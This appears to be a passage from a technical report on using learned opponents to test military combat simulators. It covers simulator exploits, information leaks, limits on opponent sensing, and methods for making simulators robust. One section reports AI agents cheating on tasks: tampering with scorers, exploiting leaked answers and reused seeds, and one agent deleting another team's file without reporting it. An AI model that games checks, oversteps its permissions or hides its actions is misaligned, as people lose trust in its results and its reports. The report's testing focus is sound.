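
Red Force Response also has a time boundary. It stops after an hour, so Red is not penalized if an aircraft would run out of missiles in minute 61.

Rules that end a trial or remove a unit can also keep a learner from finding tactics that would work. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose trials normally end when its torso drops too low. When researchers removed that rule, the humanoid promptly fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. In Atlatl, units leave the board when they fall below half strength, so a learned Red can never discover what a badly damaged unit might still achieve.

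A poor interface can weaken Red as well. McFadden and colleagues retrained an agent that looks for security flaws in web pages. Its original interface had given it the same description for several different situations. With separate descriptions, it found 85% of the flaws on average instead of 75%, although the uncertainty around both figures was wide. If Red's interface has a similar fault, a Blue system that survives has passed an easier test than the test's designers intended.

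### Agents built on language models

Red could also be an agent built on a large language model. Such an agent can read files, write code and operate other programs, so it has more ways to act outside the intended battle than a policy that chooses from a fixed list of orders.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often such agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates below for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models come from the tracker's front page, and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

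| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

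These tasks were not war games, so testers can't use the rates to predict how often a model would cheat as Red. But the rates for Google's three models alone range from 8% to 63%, so testers have good reason to measure in their own simulator how often their chosen model cheats.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in cybersecurity tests, counting any action outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that all five models tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI had not prompted them to, and it treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, also counts it as cheating when a model uses information that would not exist in the realistic setting, which in a combat simulator would be an information leak.

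An agent that cheats occasionally is harder to catch than a trained policy that uses the same exploit in every battle. If an agent cheats in 4% of its battles, a reviewer who watches ten at random has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no cheating. Testers would have to screen every run, or at least every win.

### A weak stand-in for Blue

If the real Blue software is too slow, too secret or too unfinished to use in the thousands of battles that training needs, Red trains against a substitute, such as a script or a simplified copy. Red's win against the substitute might have no bearing on the real Blue, even if the simulator models every movement and missile correctly.

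The StarCraft commander in TigerClaw trained in 8,000 battles against the game's built-in player. Goecks and colleagues could set that player to make an all-out attack, an option that the game's editor labels "suicide". Training against an enemy that always attacks prepares a commander poorly for one that waits.

McFadden and colleagues measured how training on easy targets affects an agent that attacks web applications. They trained the agent on applications that did not filter user input. It found 88.7% of the vulnerabilities in unfiltered test applications but only 29.8% in filtered ones. A second agent, trained on both kinds, found 41.1% in filtered applications. Tests on unfiltered applications alone would not have shown the difference between the two agents.

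A learned stand-in can also have exploitable weaknesses. One MiniCAGE defender was trained only against a scripted attacker that heads straight for the critical server. It averaged −19.0 against that attacker and −104.1 against one that tries to take over the whole network on the way. A learned Red facing this defender would only need to wander through the network to win. Training against both attackers changed the averages to −40.2 and −79.2, respectively, which removed the worst weakness but made the defender much worse against the direct attack.

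Dabholkar (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, found that a neural-network commander trained on custom StarCraft II maps was highly susceptible to noise injected by an adversary. If Blue will use that same network in war, and a real enemy could inject the noise, Red has found a real weakness. If the network is only a stand-in for human officers, Red's win doesn't show that the officers share its weakness.

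This distinction also matters for *The MAL Simulator*, where every defender did markedly worse against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that it had not faced before. Anyone who wants to deploy one of those defenders has reason to investigate the drop. If the defenders are meant to represent a human security team, however, the drop could simply mean that the attacker had learned how the software behaves.

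A tester who suspects a weak stand-in can replace it with a different one of similar strength and see whether Red keeps winning. The tester can also run a Red that picks its actions at random, as McFadden and colleagues recommend. In one of their environments, where agents altered records of malware's behaviour to fool a detector, random choices scored well. When a random Red does nearly as well as the trained one, the trained Red's success comes mostly from the list of actions it can choose from or the weakness of its opponent.

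### How common such faults are

Nobody knows how often learned opponents exploit simulators, because no record covers every project in which it could have happened. The closest thing to a count is McFadden and colleagues' review of 66 prominent cybersecurity studies from 2018 to 2025. Two reviewers marked each of 11 faults as present, partly present or absent in each study.

| Fault | Present | Partly present | Share of studies |
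|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled | 28 | 19 | 71% |
| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 | 68% |
| No proper analysis of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 | 67% |
| Partial information treated as complete | 20 | 20 | 61% |
| Incomplete description of the task | 4 | 35 | 59% |
| No allowance for changing opponents or conditions | 23 | 13 | 55% |
| Unclear source of the improvement | 15 | 18 | 50% |
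| Weak case for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 | 44% |
| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 41% |
| Incorrect model of the task | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Assumptions that would fail in service | 10 | 9 | 29% |

Every study had at least two of these faults. The average was 5.8 including partial cases and about 3 without them. Several of the most common faults, such as missing training settings, concern how researchers ran and reported their experiments, and an agent cannot exploit them. The most relevant faults here are oversimplified environments, found in 41% of studies, and incorrect models of the task, found in 35%. These faults gave agents something to exploit, but the figures don't show whether any agent did so. The review also excluded systems in which several agents learn together, so it has little bearing on projects that train Red and Blue against each other.

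Individual cases are published mostly by chance. Dharna and colleagues say that researchers usually share such stories informally, and 16 of the 26 in their collection had not been published before. A team that finds an exploit normally fixes the simulator and publishes results from the corrected version. The Army's impassable terrain takes up a sentence or two in a paper about something else. Military teams probably have further reasons not to publish, since a detailed account of a fault could reveal what a classified simulator contains or embarrass the contractor that built it.

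The published cases are the ones that are easy to recognise. Anyone can see that something is wrong when an agent glides across the floor on top of a box. But a simulated tank that drives 10% too fast looks like a well-handled tank, so the fault is unlikely to be reported.

Observers can also mistake a sound tactic for a fault. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, some professionals thought that the person placing the stones had made a mistake. The move was legal and helped to win the game. Go players could judge it by finishing the game, because AlphaGo had trained under exactly the rules it was playing by. A tester who sees an equally strange Red tactic cannot be sure that the simulator's rules match real combat.

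## Limiting what the opponent can see, know and do

A strange Red tactic is easier to judge if the test team wrote down Red's limits before training began. If Red reacts to a Blue aircraft it could not have detected, for example, nobody can tell without a written list whether a programmer made a mistake or someone meant Red to have that knowledge. Limits set after the battle are also easy to manipulate, because a team that dislikes a defeat can usually find something Red should not have known.

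### The list of limits

The table shows what such a list might contain for an imaginary Red air-defence battery. The values are invented.

| Limit | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Sensor range | The radar detects fighters out to 120 km if no terrain blocks its view |
| Noise | Typical position error of 200 m |
| Delay | A new track reaches the commander after 12 seconds |
| False tracks | Two an hour on average, each lasting about 30 seconds |
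| Rate of action | One order per launcher every 10 seconds, with no saving up of unused orders |
| Precision | Launchers move to surveyed sites only |
| Communications | Batteries share tracks by a radio link that Blue can jam |
| Knowledge of Blue | Published aircraft performance, but not Blue's software |
| Practice | 50 rehearsals against an estimate of Blue, none against the exact system |

McFadden and colleagues recommend stating the meaning of every value a learner receives. Of the 66 cybersecurity studies they reviewed, 22 were unclear about what the learner observed and 14 about what it could do.

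Range and noise need separate entries because a simulator can hide distant units and still report nearby ones perfectly. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles for testing learned teams, has extensions that treat the two separately. According to *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023), SMACv2 restricts what units observe, while MessySMAC also makes the observations random.

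It is easy to give a simulated opponent perfect communications by accident. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a StarCraft II controller that, in small battles, chooses every unit's action from one shared picture of the enemy. A Red force built this way would act as if it had a perfect radio network.

Limits can also make Red too weak. A radar crew remembers where an aircraft was when it disappeared behind a hill, but a policy that receives only the current radar picture has no record of that position. McFadden and colleagues suggest including recent observations in the input or using a network with memory.

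How much a cap on rehearsals limits Red depends on how Red learns. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read a simulator's source code and write small programs to control the units. In a SMAC battle of three ranged units against five melee units, a standard learning algorithm needed about 1.6 million simulation steps to reach an 80% win rate, while the language model's programs needed about 19,400. A cap that would severely limit an ordinary learner might therefore barely affect a Red force designed by a language model.

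### How information leaks in

The interface that Goecks and colleagues want for querying the state of the simulated world can also give Red information that its sensors have not supplied. The simplest way to program Red's inputs is to copy the simulator's own list of units, including their true positions. Even if the hidden units are deleted from that list, another input, such as the distance to the nearest enemy, can reveal them if it is still calculated from the full version. A menu of permitted orders can also reveal hidden units. If "fire at aircraft 7" appears only when aircraft 7 is in range, Red learns roughly where the aircraft is without using a sensor.

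Error messages can also leak information to the opponent. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training an AI agent in many software environments, found that 60 of them gave the agent some form of the reference answer. The usual causes were feedback text, hidden data attached to a tool's output, and error messages meant to help the agent try again. A combat simulator would leak information in the same way if it rejected an order with the message "target out of range by 4 km".

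Red can also learn to predict chance events if the simulator repeats its random numbers. A simulator draws its chance events from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If every training battle uses the same seed, Blue's third missile may miss every time, and Red can learn to fly straight at it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark whose builders caught AI agents tuning their work to seeds that the scoring program reused.

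Timing can reveal events that are missing from the data Red receives. If the simulator updates Red whenever anything happens anywhere, even an empty update shows that something has happened. A simulator may also run more slowly when many units are close together, and Red could measure the slowdown if it had access to a real clock. Sending updates at fixed intervals and giving Red only simulated time prevents both leaks.

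Red can exploit a fixed scenario by memorising it, even if none of its inputs are faulty. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that could see only the clock and their own identification number. These blind policies did as well as policies with normal observations in at least four of SMAC's 14 scenarios, and failed to learn anything useful in only four. Once Ellis and colleagues randomised the unit types and starting positions, blind policies could no longer learn to win.

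Red's developers can also build hidden knowledge into the policy. Zhang and colleagues compared programs that a language model wrote with and without access to the simulator's source code. Both kinds received the same observations during play. In a maze of four rooms, the source code showed that each internal wall had exactly one opening, so a program that had found the opening could treat the rest of the wall as solid without checking. Programs written with the code needed 28.4 moves on average, compared with 34.4 for those written without it. The gap was far larger when the language model had to work from recorded data on a simulated kitchen robot. On one dataset, the robot completed all four tasks in 92% of trials with the code and 3% without it. Inspecting Red's inputs during a battle would not reveal such an advantage, so the list of limits has to cover what Red's developers may read.

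### What the critic may see during training

Some training methods show part of the learning system the truth on purpose, and this is not necessarily a leak. In these methods, the actor is the policy that chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted. In a simple version, each update changes the actor's settings in proportion to

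(G − V(s)) ∇ log π(a | o),

where π(a | o) is the probability that the actor chooses action a after observing o, ∇ log π(a | o) is the direction of change that makes a more likely, G is the reward that followed, and V(s) is the critic's prediction from the true state s.

Suppose Blue hides a missile launcher behind the left hill in half the battles and behind the right hill in the others. A critic that is given the launcher's position can distinguish losses caused by bad luck from those caused by poor flying, which speeds up learning. But the actor cannot learn to choose its side based on where the launcher is, because its observations are the same in both cases.

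Giving the critic extra information during training can have a large benefit. The critic for DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, also received the opponent's observations during training. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports a controlled comparison in which the trained program won 82% of its games when the critic had received this information and 22% when it had not. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes a similar method for teams, in which the critic receives every agent's observations and actions, but each agent acts only on its own observations after training.

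The separation fails if the actor and critic share a part of the network that takes in the true state. A tester can check for this by deleting the critic and confirming that Red still runs and plays the same way. AlphaStar needed only 55 million of its 139 million weights to play. The hidden positions also have to vary enough between training battles. If the launcher were behind the right hill in 95% of those battles, the actor would learn to fly left without seeing the launcher.

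### Testing for leaks

The most direct leak test is to move a Blue unit that Red cannot detect and see whether Red's behaviour changes. The tester pauses a battle, copies it, and in the copy moves the hidden unit to another place Red's sensors cannot reach. Red's inputs and the probability of each action should be identical in both versions. Comparing only the chosen actions is less reliable, because many policies choose partly at random.

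The tester can then run both versions forward until Red could first have learned of the move. Other Blue units have to repeat recorded movements during this time, or Red may legitimately see them reacting to the hidden unit. The tester also has to control the random numbers, because moving one unit can change how many the simulator draws, which alters unrelated events and produces a false alarm. The tester should also move a unit that Red can see, because a policy that ignores that move too would pass the test even if its inputs leaked.

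Memorisation needs different tests. A tester can train a Red that sees only the clock, as Ellis and colleagues did, and measure how often it wins. The tester can also change the scenario after training. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) describes an agent that had learned to cross a map with obstacles and followed the same path after the researchers removed every obstacle. Replaying Red's wins with new seeds would expose a policy that relies on one lucky sequence.

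Finding a leak does not show that it caused the win. Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 records of AI agents at work and required evidence that the agent had used the leaked information and that its score had benefited. They measure the effect as

G = S(exploit) − S(intended),

where G is now the inflation of the score, S(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and S(intended) is the score on the same task without it. In the cases where they could make this comparison, the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00.

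For a learned Red, S(intended) should come from retraining, because blanking out an input can break a policy that did not misuse it. Zhang and colleagues took a program that always solved a simple maze and gave it a view of the whole maze instead of a small area. Its success rate fell to zero because it could not read the new format, and one revision brought it back to 100%.

To measure the effect of the possible ammunition leak in Red Force Response, a tester would train several Reds without the ammunition input. The leak would explain little of the 91% win rate if these Reds still won about 85% of their battles, but most of it if they won 30%. Because results vary between training runs, several are necessary, and McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five.

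### Cheating bots and AlphaStar

StarCraft II has long had opponents with unfair advantages. *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014) describes a built-in opponent whose workers bring back 40% more minerals per trip than a player's workers, and a fan-made one that sees the whole map while the human sees only areas near friendly units. *TStarBots* (2018) reports that the top three of the game's ten built-in levels cheat, with advantages such as full vision and faster resource gathering. The paper's two programs, one learned and one scripted, could beat all ten levels.

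These results do not show how much full vision helps, because it came with other advantages. A recent result has a similar problem. Ma and colleagues' controller won both its games against the strongest built-in level that doesn't cheat, then lost its only game against the next level, which has a vision advantage. But in that game its army was worth 900 resource points to the opponent's 1,525 after five minutes, and it never attacked.

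AlphaStar is a better-documented case because DeepMind tightened its limits between versions.

| | December 2018 | Final version, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Details of all visible units on the map at once | Full details only inside a movable camera view |
| Actions | About 280 a minute on average, under looser limits | At most 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds |
| Delay | 350 ms on average from observation to action | About 110 ms from observation to action, with 370 ms on average between observations |
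| Training | Up to 14 days | 44 days |
| Result | Beat two professionals 5–0 each | Rated above 99.8% of ranked human players |

AlphaStar's average action rate in 2018 was lower than either professional's, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) credited the wins to better decisions instead of speed or the wider view. Korzekwa's *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019) found that the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz reached his highest rates early in the game by flicking between groups of units, which achieved little, while AlphaStar saved its bursts for combat, where every action was precise. Human professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, while AlphaStar's combat peak was nearly 500 or more in every game it won against Komincz. The average rates therefore did not show AlphaStar's speed advantage in combat, where it mattered. For the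 same reason, a military Red needs a cap on its orders over short periods, or it may save them for a minute of superhuman speed.

In January 2019, Komincz beat an AlphaStar prototype that had to move a camera. This is weak evidence about the camera's effect, because it was one game and the prototype had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa says Komincz may also have found a flaw in AlphaStar by his sixth game against it, but Korzekwa thinks the camera and the short training mattered more. Vinyals and colleagues later tested the camera limit more carefully, using versions that had only learned to imitate human players. These beat a built-in opponent 96% of the time without the limit and 87% with it.

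The final version reached the top league with all three playable races, so AlphaStar did not need the wider view to play well. But it had also trained three times as long as the earlier version, which makes comparing the two a poor way to measure how much the limits weakened its play.

The final version of AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It received facts that humans have to infer or remember, such as how soon a visible enemy could fire again, and it could select units anywhere on the map. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, the other professional AlphaStar had beaten in 2018, judged its play fair, though he was by then a co-author of the paper. DeepMind had also consulted professional players and the game's publisher when setting the limits. A military test team could similarly ask radar operators and pilots to review its limits on Red, preferably people who had no part in building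 it.

### Language models that already know the battle

A language model can have information about a battle that no sensor has reported. In a scenario based on the Normandy landings of June 1944, the training text of a model playing the German commander may include where the Allies landed. It may also include a published exercise plan or the simulator's manual.

Shao and colleagues examined a task in which an agent had to find an efficient sequence of comparisons for sorting numbers. The agent submitted the best published solution and received full marks, but its records contained no sign of a search, so it may have remembered the answer. A Red that recalls a famous manoeuvre in this way gives no evidence that it could have found the manoeuvre itself.

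Some prior knowledge is legitimate, since real commanders also read history and foreign doctrine. The list of limits should allow Red to know whatever the real enemy could have read before the battle, but not how the battle turned out. *Avalon-M1* applies a similar rule to forecasting and trading tasks, treating any data dated after the agent's first decision as a leak. If Red can search the web or a document store, the tester has to apply the same cutoff to those sources.

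A tester can begin by giving the model the opening briefing and asking it to name the battle and predict Blue's moves. Detailed correct answers suggest that the model recognises the scenario, but wrong answers don't rule this out, because a model may use knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers.

Changing the scenario is a stronger check. *Avalon-M1* describes altering the historical storms in an insurance simulator so that the model could not identify the season. A war-game designer could change the names and dates and mirror the map while keeping distances and forces the same. If the learned Red wins less often on the altered version, and a scripted Red does equally well on both, the learned Red was probably relying on memory.

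The tester can also change the fact being withheld from Red, such as the landing site. If Blue lands somewhere other than Normandy and Red still moves its reserves to Normandy before any sensor or intelligence report points there, Red is likely acting on the historical record. If Red does this in several battles with different landing sites, coincidence becomes less plausible.

### Giving Red too much on purpose

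Some testers will want to ignore these limits deliberately, and they have a good argument. A perfectly played Red can always disregard extra information, so against a fixed Blue

W(full) ≥ W(limited),

where W is the highest win rate that any policy could achieve with full or limited information. If no all-seeing Red could win more than 20% of battles, no Red with realistic sensors could either, at least in that simulator. Some competitions have simply given both sides perfect information, as the AlphaDogfight Trials did.

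A learned Red may fall well short of the best possible play. Vinyals and colleagues found that raising AlphaStar's action limit made it slightly weaker, possibly because it spent its training on fine control instead of strategy. In one SMAC battle, Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary learner won 84% of the time with a short sight range and 66% with a long one, although the results varied widely between training runs. Blue's survival against an all-seeing Red is therefore encouraging, but a Red with less information might still do better.

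An all-seeing Red also has no need to search. A real air-defence battery may have to switch on its radar to find Blue, which gives Blue a chance to locate the battery. Red's winning tactic may depend on never taking that risk. Decoys will not fool a Red that knows which aircraft are real, so if engineers retrained Blue against it, Blue might stop using decoys that would work well in a real war.

Adaptive stress testing goes further by letting the tester's search control random events in the simulator. In the version described in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the search chooses the random seed at each step, so it can steer events without seeing the simulator's hidden state. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) says the method aims to find the most probable failures, and describes its earlier use to find likely paths to a mid-air collision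 in tests of a prototype collision-avoidance system. The method produces a possible route to failure and an estimate of its likelihood, which depends on the probabilities built into the simulator. This estimate is not an enemy's win rate, because no enemy can choose how random events turn out.

If Blue loses to an over-informed Red, Blue may be vulnerable to an enemy with the same knowledge. The next step is to remove that knowledge in stages, retraining Red each time. Suppose Red wins 85% of battles when it knows Blue's true positions, 80% when its information is two minutes old and 30% when it is ten minutes old. The test team can then ask intelligence analysts whether the enemy could track Blue with a delay of only a few minutes. The specifications of Red's radar may not be enough to answer this, because the enemy could also use satellites, spies or a stolen copy of Blue's software.

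## Making the simulator harder to exploit

Limiting Red's information does not correct the simulator's false physics, so a test team also has to change the simulator or how Red trains in it. The team would normally repair the simulator first, then add noise and randomise parameters, and finally use methods that need several models or tests on real equipment. All of these methods can also remove tactics that a real enemy could use.

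### Patching faults and retraining

The simplest method is to use Red to find faults in the simulator. The team trains Red, studies its wins, corrects any fault it can confirm, and trains Red again. Retraining from scratch is safer, because an old policy may keep behavior it learned by exploiting the fault.

A program that predicts who will win could reduce the time needed to study the wins. Li and Castor (2026), in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, trained four such programs on simulated two-against-two air battles. The pilots were AI agents from Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), an air-combat programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The best program used 53 features, such as distance, altitude, speed and remaining missiles, and picked the right winner in 91.7% of battles. A test team could start with the battles that such a program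 gets wrong, about 8% of the total. But the team would have to train the program on battles that predate the Red policy under review. If it trained the program on battles in which Red always used an exploit, the program would predict those wins correctly, and the team would miss them by looking only at wrong predictions.

Patching also introduces bias, because Red's wins mostly reveal faults that help Red. Suppose a simulator makes Red's missiles 10% too fast and Blue's radar 10% too good. Red's tactics will expose the missile error, and once the team corrects it, the simulator will favour Blue. The team can look for faults that help Blue by training a Blue learner against a fixed Red. It should also support each patch with evidence that doesn't depend on who won, such as firing data or a law of physics.

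The team needs a stopping rule before it starts, or it will be tempted to stop as soon as Blue wins. It could stop after k fresh training runs in a row, each from a different random start, have exposed no new fault. If each run has a probability q of exposing one, the probability of k clean runs is

(1 − q)ᵏ.

Ten clean runs rule out only values of q above about 26% at the 95% confidence level, and thirty rule out values above about 10%. At 16 hours a run, as in Red Force Response, thirty runs would take 20 days on one machine, or 16 hours on thirty machines. A different learning algorithm might still find an exploit that all thirty runs missed.

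### Adding noise where the simulator is weakest

A team often knows that part of its simulator is poor but lacks the data to correct it. Nick Jakobi, a researcher at the University of Sussex, worked on this problem in the 1990s in evolutionary robotics, which develops robot controllers by repeatedly keeping the ones that score best and varying them. His "minimal simulations" accurately model only the few features of the world that the desired behaviour needs. Everything else varies randomly from trial to trial, by so much that a controller relying on it will fail. The accurate features also vary slightly, because even good measurements contain some error.

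The team might trust its model of how well a Red aircraft turns but not its model of how well radar picks out low-flying aircraft against the ground. It would then vary Blue's low-altitude detection range widely between battles. If the range varied only within each battle and always averaged 40 km, Red could learn to rely on that average.

Too much simulated noise can be as misleading as too little. In 1995, Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulations with different amounts of noise. The real robot's behaviour matched the simulation best when the noise was realistic.

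The errors also need realistic correlations. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, another early paper on evolving robot controllers, combined independent sensor noise with noise that several readings share, and transfer to the real robot improved. Suppose a radar's typical position error is 200 m. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 readings cuts the error to 40 m. If half the variance comes from something common to all the readings, such as a misaligned antenna, averaging cuts the error only to about 144 m. A Red trained with independent noise could learn tactics that need 40 m precision, which no real crew would have.

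*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) lists errors that a fighter's sensors produce. Warning receivers report threats that aren't there, and infrared sensors lose targets against a low-contrast sky. Without GPS, an aircraft's estimate of its own position can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more, and averaging does not remove the drift. The AI pilots of the X-62A did not face these errors in their live engagements because they received the adversary's data directly instead of through sensors.

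Added noise also prevents Red from learning real tactics in the noisy part of the simulator. If low-altitude detection is random, Red will never discover a real gap in Blue's low-level radar coverage. The team should record which parts it has made noisy and use other means to examine the tactics that depend on them.

### Randomising parameters: the quadcopter test

Domain randomisation applies similar variation to the simulator's fixed parameters, such as mass, drag and engine power. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured how much randomisation helps. They trained neural networks to race a 3-inch and a 5-inch four-rotor drone around a figure-eight track with seven gates. They estimated each drone's parameters from manual flights, then multiplied each parameter during training by a random number between 1 − p and 1 + p, with p set to 0, 10, 20 or 30%. They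 then flew each network three times for 12 seconds and repeated the flights in the simulator from the same starting conditions.

The table gives the average number of gates passed.

| Randomisation | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 5.7 | 59.3 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 46 | 38.7 | 58 | 46.3 |
| 20% | 43 | 35.3 | 58 | 48.3 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41.7 |

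Networks trained without randomisation scored highest in simulation but soon missed the gates in real flight. On both drones, 10% randomisation did better than 30%. On the larger drone, 20% passed slightly more gates than 10%, but 10% was best on both drones by the reward used in training, which measures progress along the track. Going from 0 to 10% matters far more than the differences among the other settings, which rest on three flights each.

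Randomisation protects only within the range the team chooses. In simulation, the networks trained for one drone crashed almost every time on the other, even with 30% randomisation, because the two drones' parameters differed by more than that. Ferede and colleagues also trained a general network on ranges wide enough to include both drones, and it passed 31 gates on the smaller drone and 46 on the larger.

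A team can reduce the randomisation it needs by measuring the real system first. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV*, measured the response lag and drag of a drone that moves in a vertical plane, and built both into the simulator. They based the simulated sensor noise on the real sensors' accuracy. Noise and aerodynamic uncertainty stayed at zero for the first tenth of training, then rose to full strength by the halfway point, so that the network could learn the basics first. The network then performed flips on the real drone without further training.

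Wang and Zhao also limited how sharply the network's output could change with its input. For any two situations s₁ and s₂, the policy f had to satisfy

‖f(s₁) − f(s₂)‖ ≤ L ‖s₁ − s₂‖,

where L is a fixed constant. A Red policy under this limit could not switch from retreat to attack because its position had changed by a metre, which would block some exploits that depend on exact values. It would also make a legitimate sharp decision harder to learn, such as holding fire until a target comes into range.

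### How much precision to remove

Randomisation weakens every tactic that needs an exact value, whether or not that value matches reality. In a hypothetical example, Blue's missiles have a range of 100 km in the simulator, and Red has three possible tactics.

- **A false tactic** uses a software fault in a band 1 km wide near the edge of missile range. Red wins 90% of battles if it flies in the band and 20% if it misses it.
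- **A real but precise tactic** is to wait just outside missile range and attack when Blue is distracted. Red wins 80% if it waits within the right 5 km and 30% otherwise.
- **A massed attack** wins 50% wherever the edge is.

Suppose the missile range varies evenly between battles by up to 2 km either way, and Red isn't told its value. The edge could then be anywhere in a 4 km interval, so Red is in the 1 km band a quarter of the time. The false tactic wins 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 20 = 37.5% of battles. The same calculation gives the other entries.

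| Variation in missile range | False tactic | Precise real tactic | Massed attack | Red learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | 50% | The false tactic |
| 2 km either way | 37.5% | 80% | 50% | The precise real tactic |
| 10 km either way | 23.5% | 42.5% | 50% | The massed attack |

With the widest variation, Blue's measured loss rate falls from 90% to 50%, but this hides a real weakness, because an enemy that knew the missile's range to within 2 km could still win 80% of the time. The team may think it has only removed an exploit.

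The right amount of variation therefore depends on what the enemy would know, which is different from what the testers know. If the testers are unsure of the missile's range by 10 km but think the enemy knows it to within 2 km, they can vary the range by 10 km and give Red an estimate that is wrong by up to 2 km. Red's results will then resemble the middle row. The false tactic would do better if Red received the exact range, because Red could find the faulty band in every battle.

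The simulator should also draw new values for Red's own equipment in each battle, and tell Red what they are. Analysts may know only that a foreign missile's range is somewhere between 80 and 100 km, but the crew that fires it knows much more. Ferede and colleagues gave their drone-racing network the parameters drawn for its drone and found no clear improvement. They had not expected this and think it needs more study. Knowing the parameters probably matters more to a commander deciding when to fire, since a cautious guess about range could keep Red from shooting at all.

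### Training in several models

Randomising a simulator's parameters doesn't add anything its programmers left out, such as fuel in Red Force Response. A second simulator, preferably from a different team, may include what the first one lacks. *Bridging the Reality Gap* (Eaton, 2016) used two simulators to evolve whole-body movements for Nao, a small humanoid robot.

The way the team combines scores from the two simulators can change which tactic Red chooses. Suppose an exploit wins 90% of battles in one simulator and 20% in the other, while a legitimate tactic wins 50% in both. If the team averages the scores, the exploit gets 55% and Red still chooses it. If the team uses the lower score, the exploit gets 20% and Red chooses the legitimate tactic.

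But the lower score can also come from the simulator that is wrong. If one simulator correctly models a gap in Blue's radar coverage and the other leaves it out, scoring by the lower result teaches Red to ignore a real weakness. The team should therefore also train a Red in each simulator separately and compare the tactics.

The main drawback is having to build and maintain the second simulator. Training may also slow to the pace of the slower simulator. And once Red has trained in a simulator, testers can no longer use it as an independent check when they replay a suspicious win.

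### Penalising moves that the models disagree about

With several models, a team can measure how much their predictions differ and charge Red for relying on uncertain ones. The reward becomes

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, u(s, a) measures the disagreement, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose five models predict the probability that a Red missile will hit, and a hit is worth one point. For a shot at 30 km they predict 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62%, which average 60% with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. For a low-altitude shot at 60 km they predict 10, 30, 40, 50 and 80%, which average 42% with a standard deviation of about 23 points. With λ = 1, subtracting the standard deviation lowers the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.59 for the near shot and from 0.42 to 0.19 for the far one. Red can still take the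 far shot, but it now benefits from doing so only if its other options are worth less than 0.19.

Two methods published in 2020 apply this idea to policies trained on recorded data. MOPO subtracts a penalty as above, while MOReL ends the simulated episode with a low reward once the disagreement passes a threshold. A team with only one simulator can instead base the penalty on its test records, for example by increasing it the further Red goes from any measured combination of speed, altitude and range.

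The penalty should apply to uncertainty about the model, not to ordinary chance. If all five models give a shot a 50% chance of hitting, the result is unpredictable, but the penalty is zero because their predictions are the same. The penalty should not discourage such shots, because real crews take chances too.

Five models that were trained on the same firing trials, or that all leave out fuel, may agree because they share the same error, which a penalty on disagreement will not detect.

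The more serious drawback is that surprising real tactics often lie where data are scarce, because nobody thought to test them. A strong penalty steers Red back towards familiar tactics, which defeats much of the purpose of using a learned opponent. Training several Reds with different values of λ, including zero, is better. If Red wins 85% of battles with no penalty and 80% with a strong one, the weakness it exploits does not depend much on the uncertain parts of the simulator. If the win rate drops to 30%, the team knows where it needs more evidence, but not yet whether the original tactic works only in the simulator.

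### Uncertainty in DARPA's air-combat models

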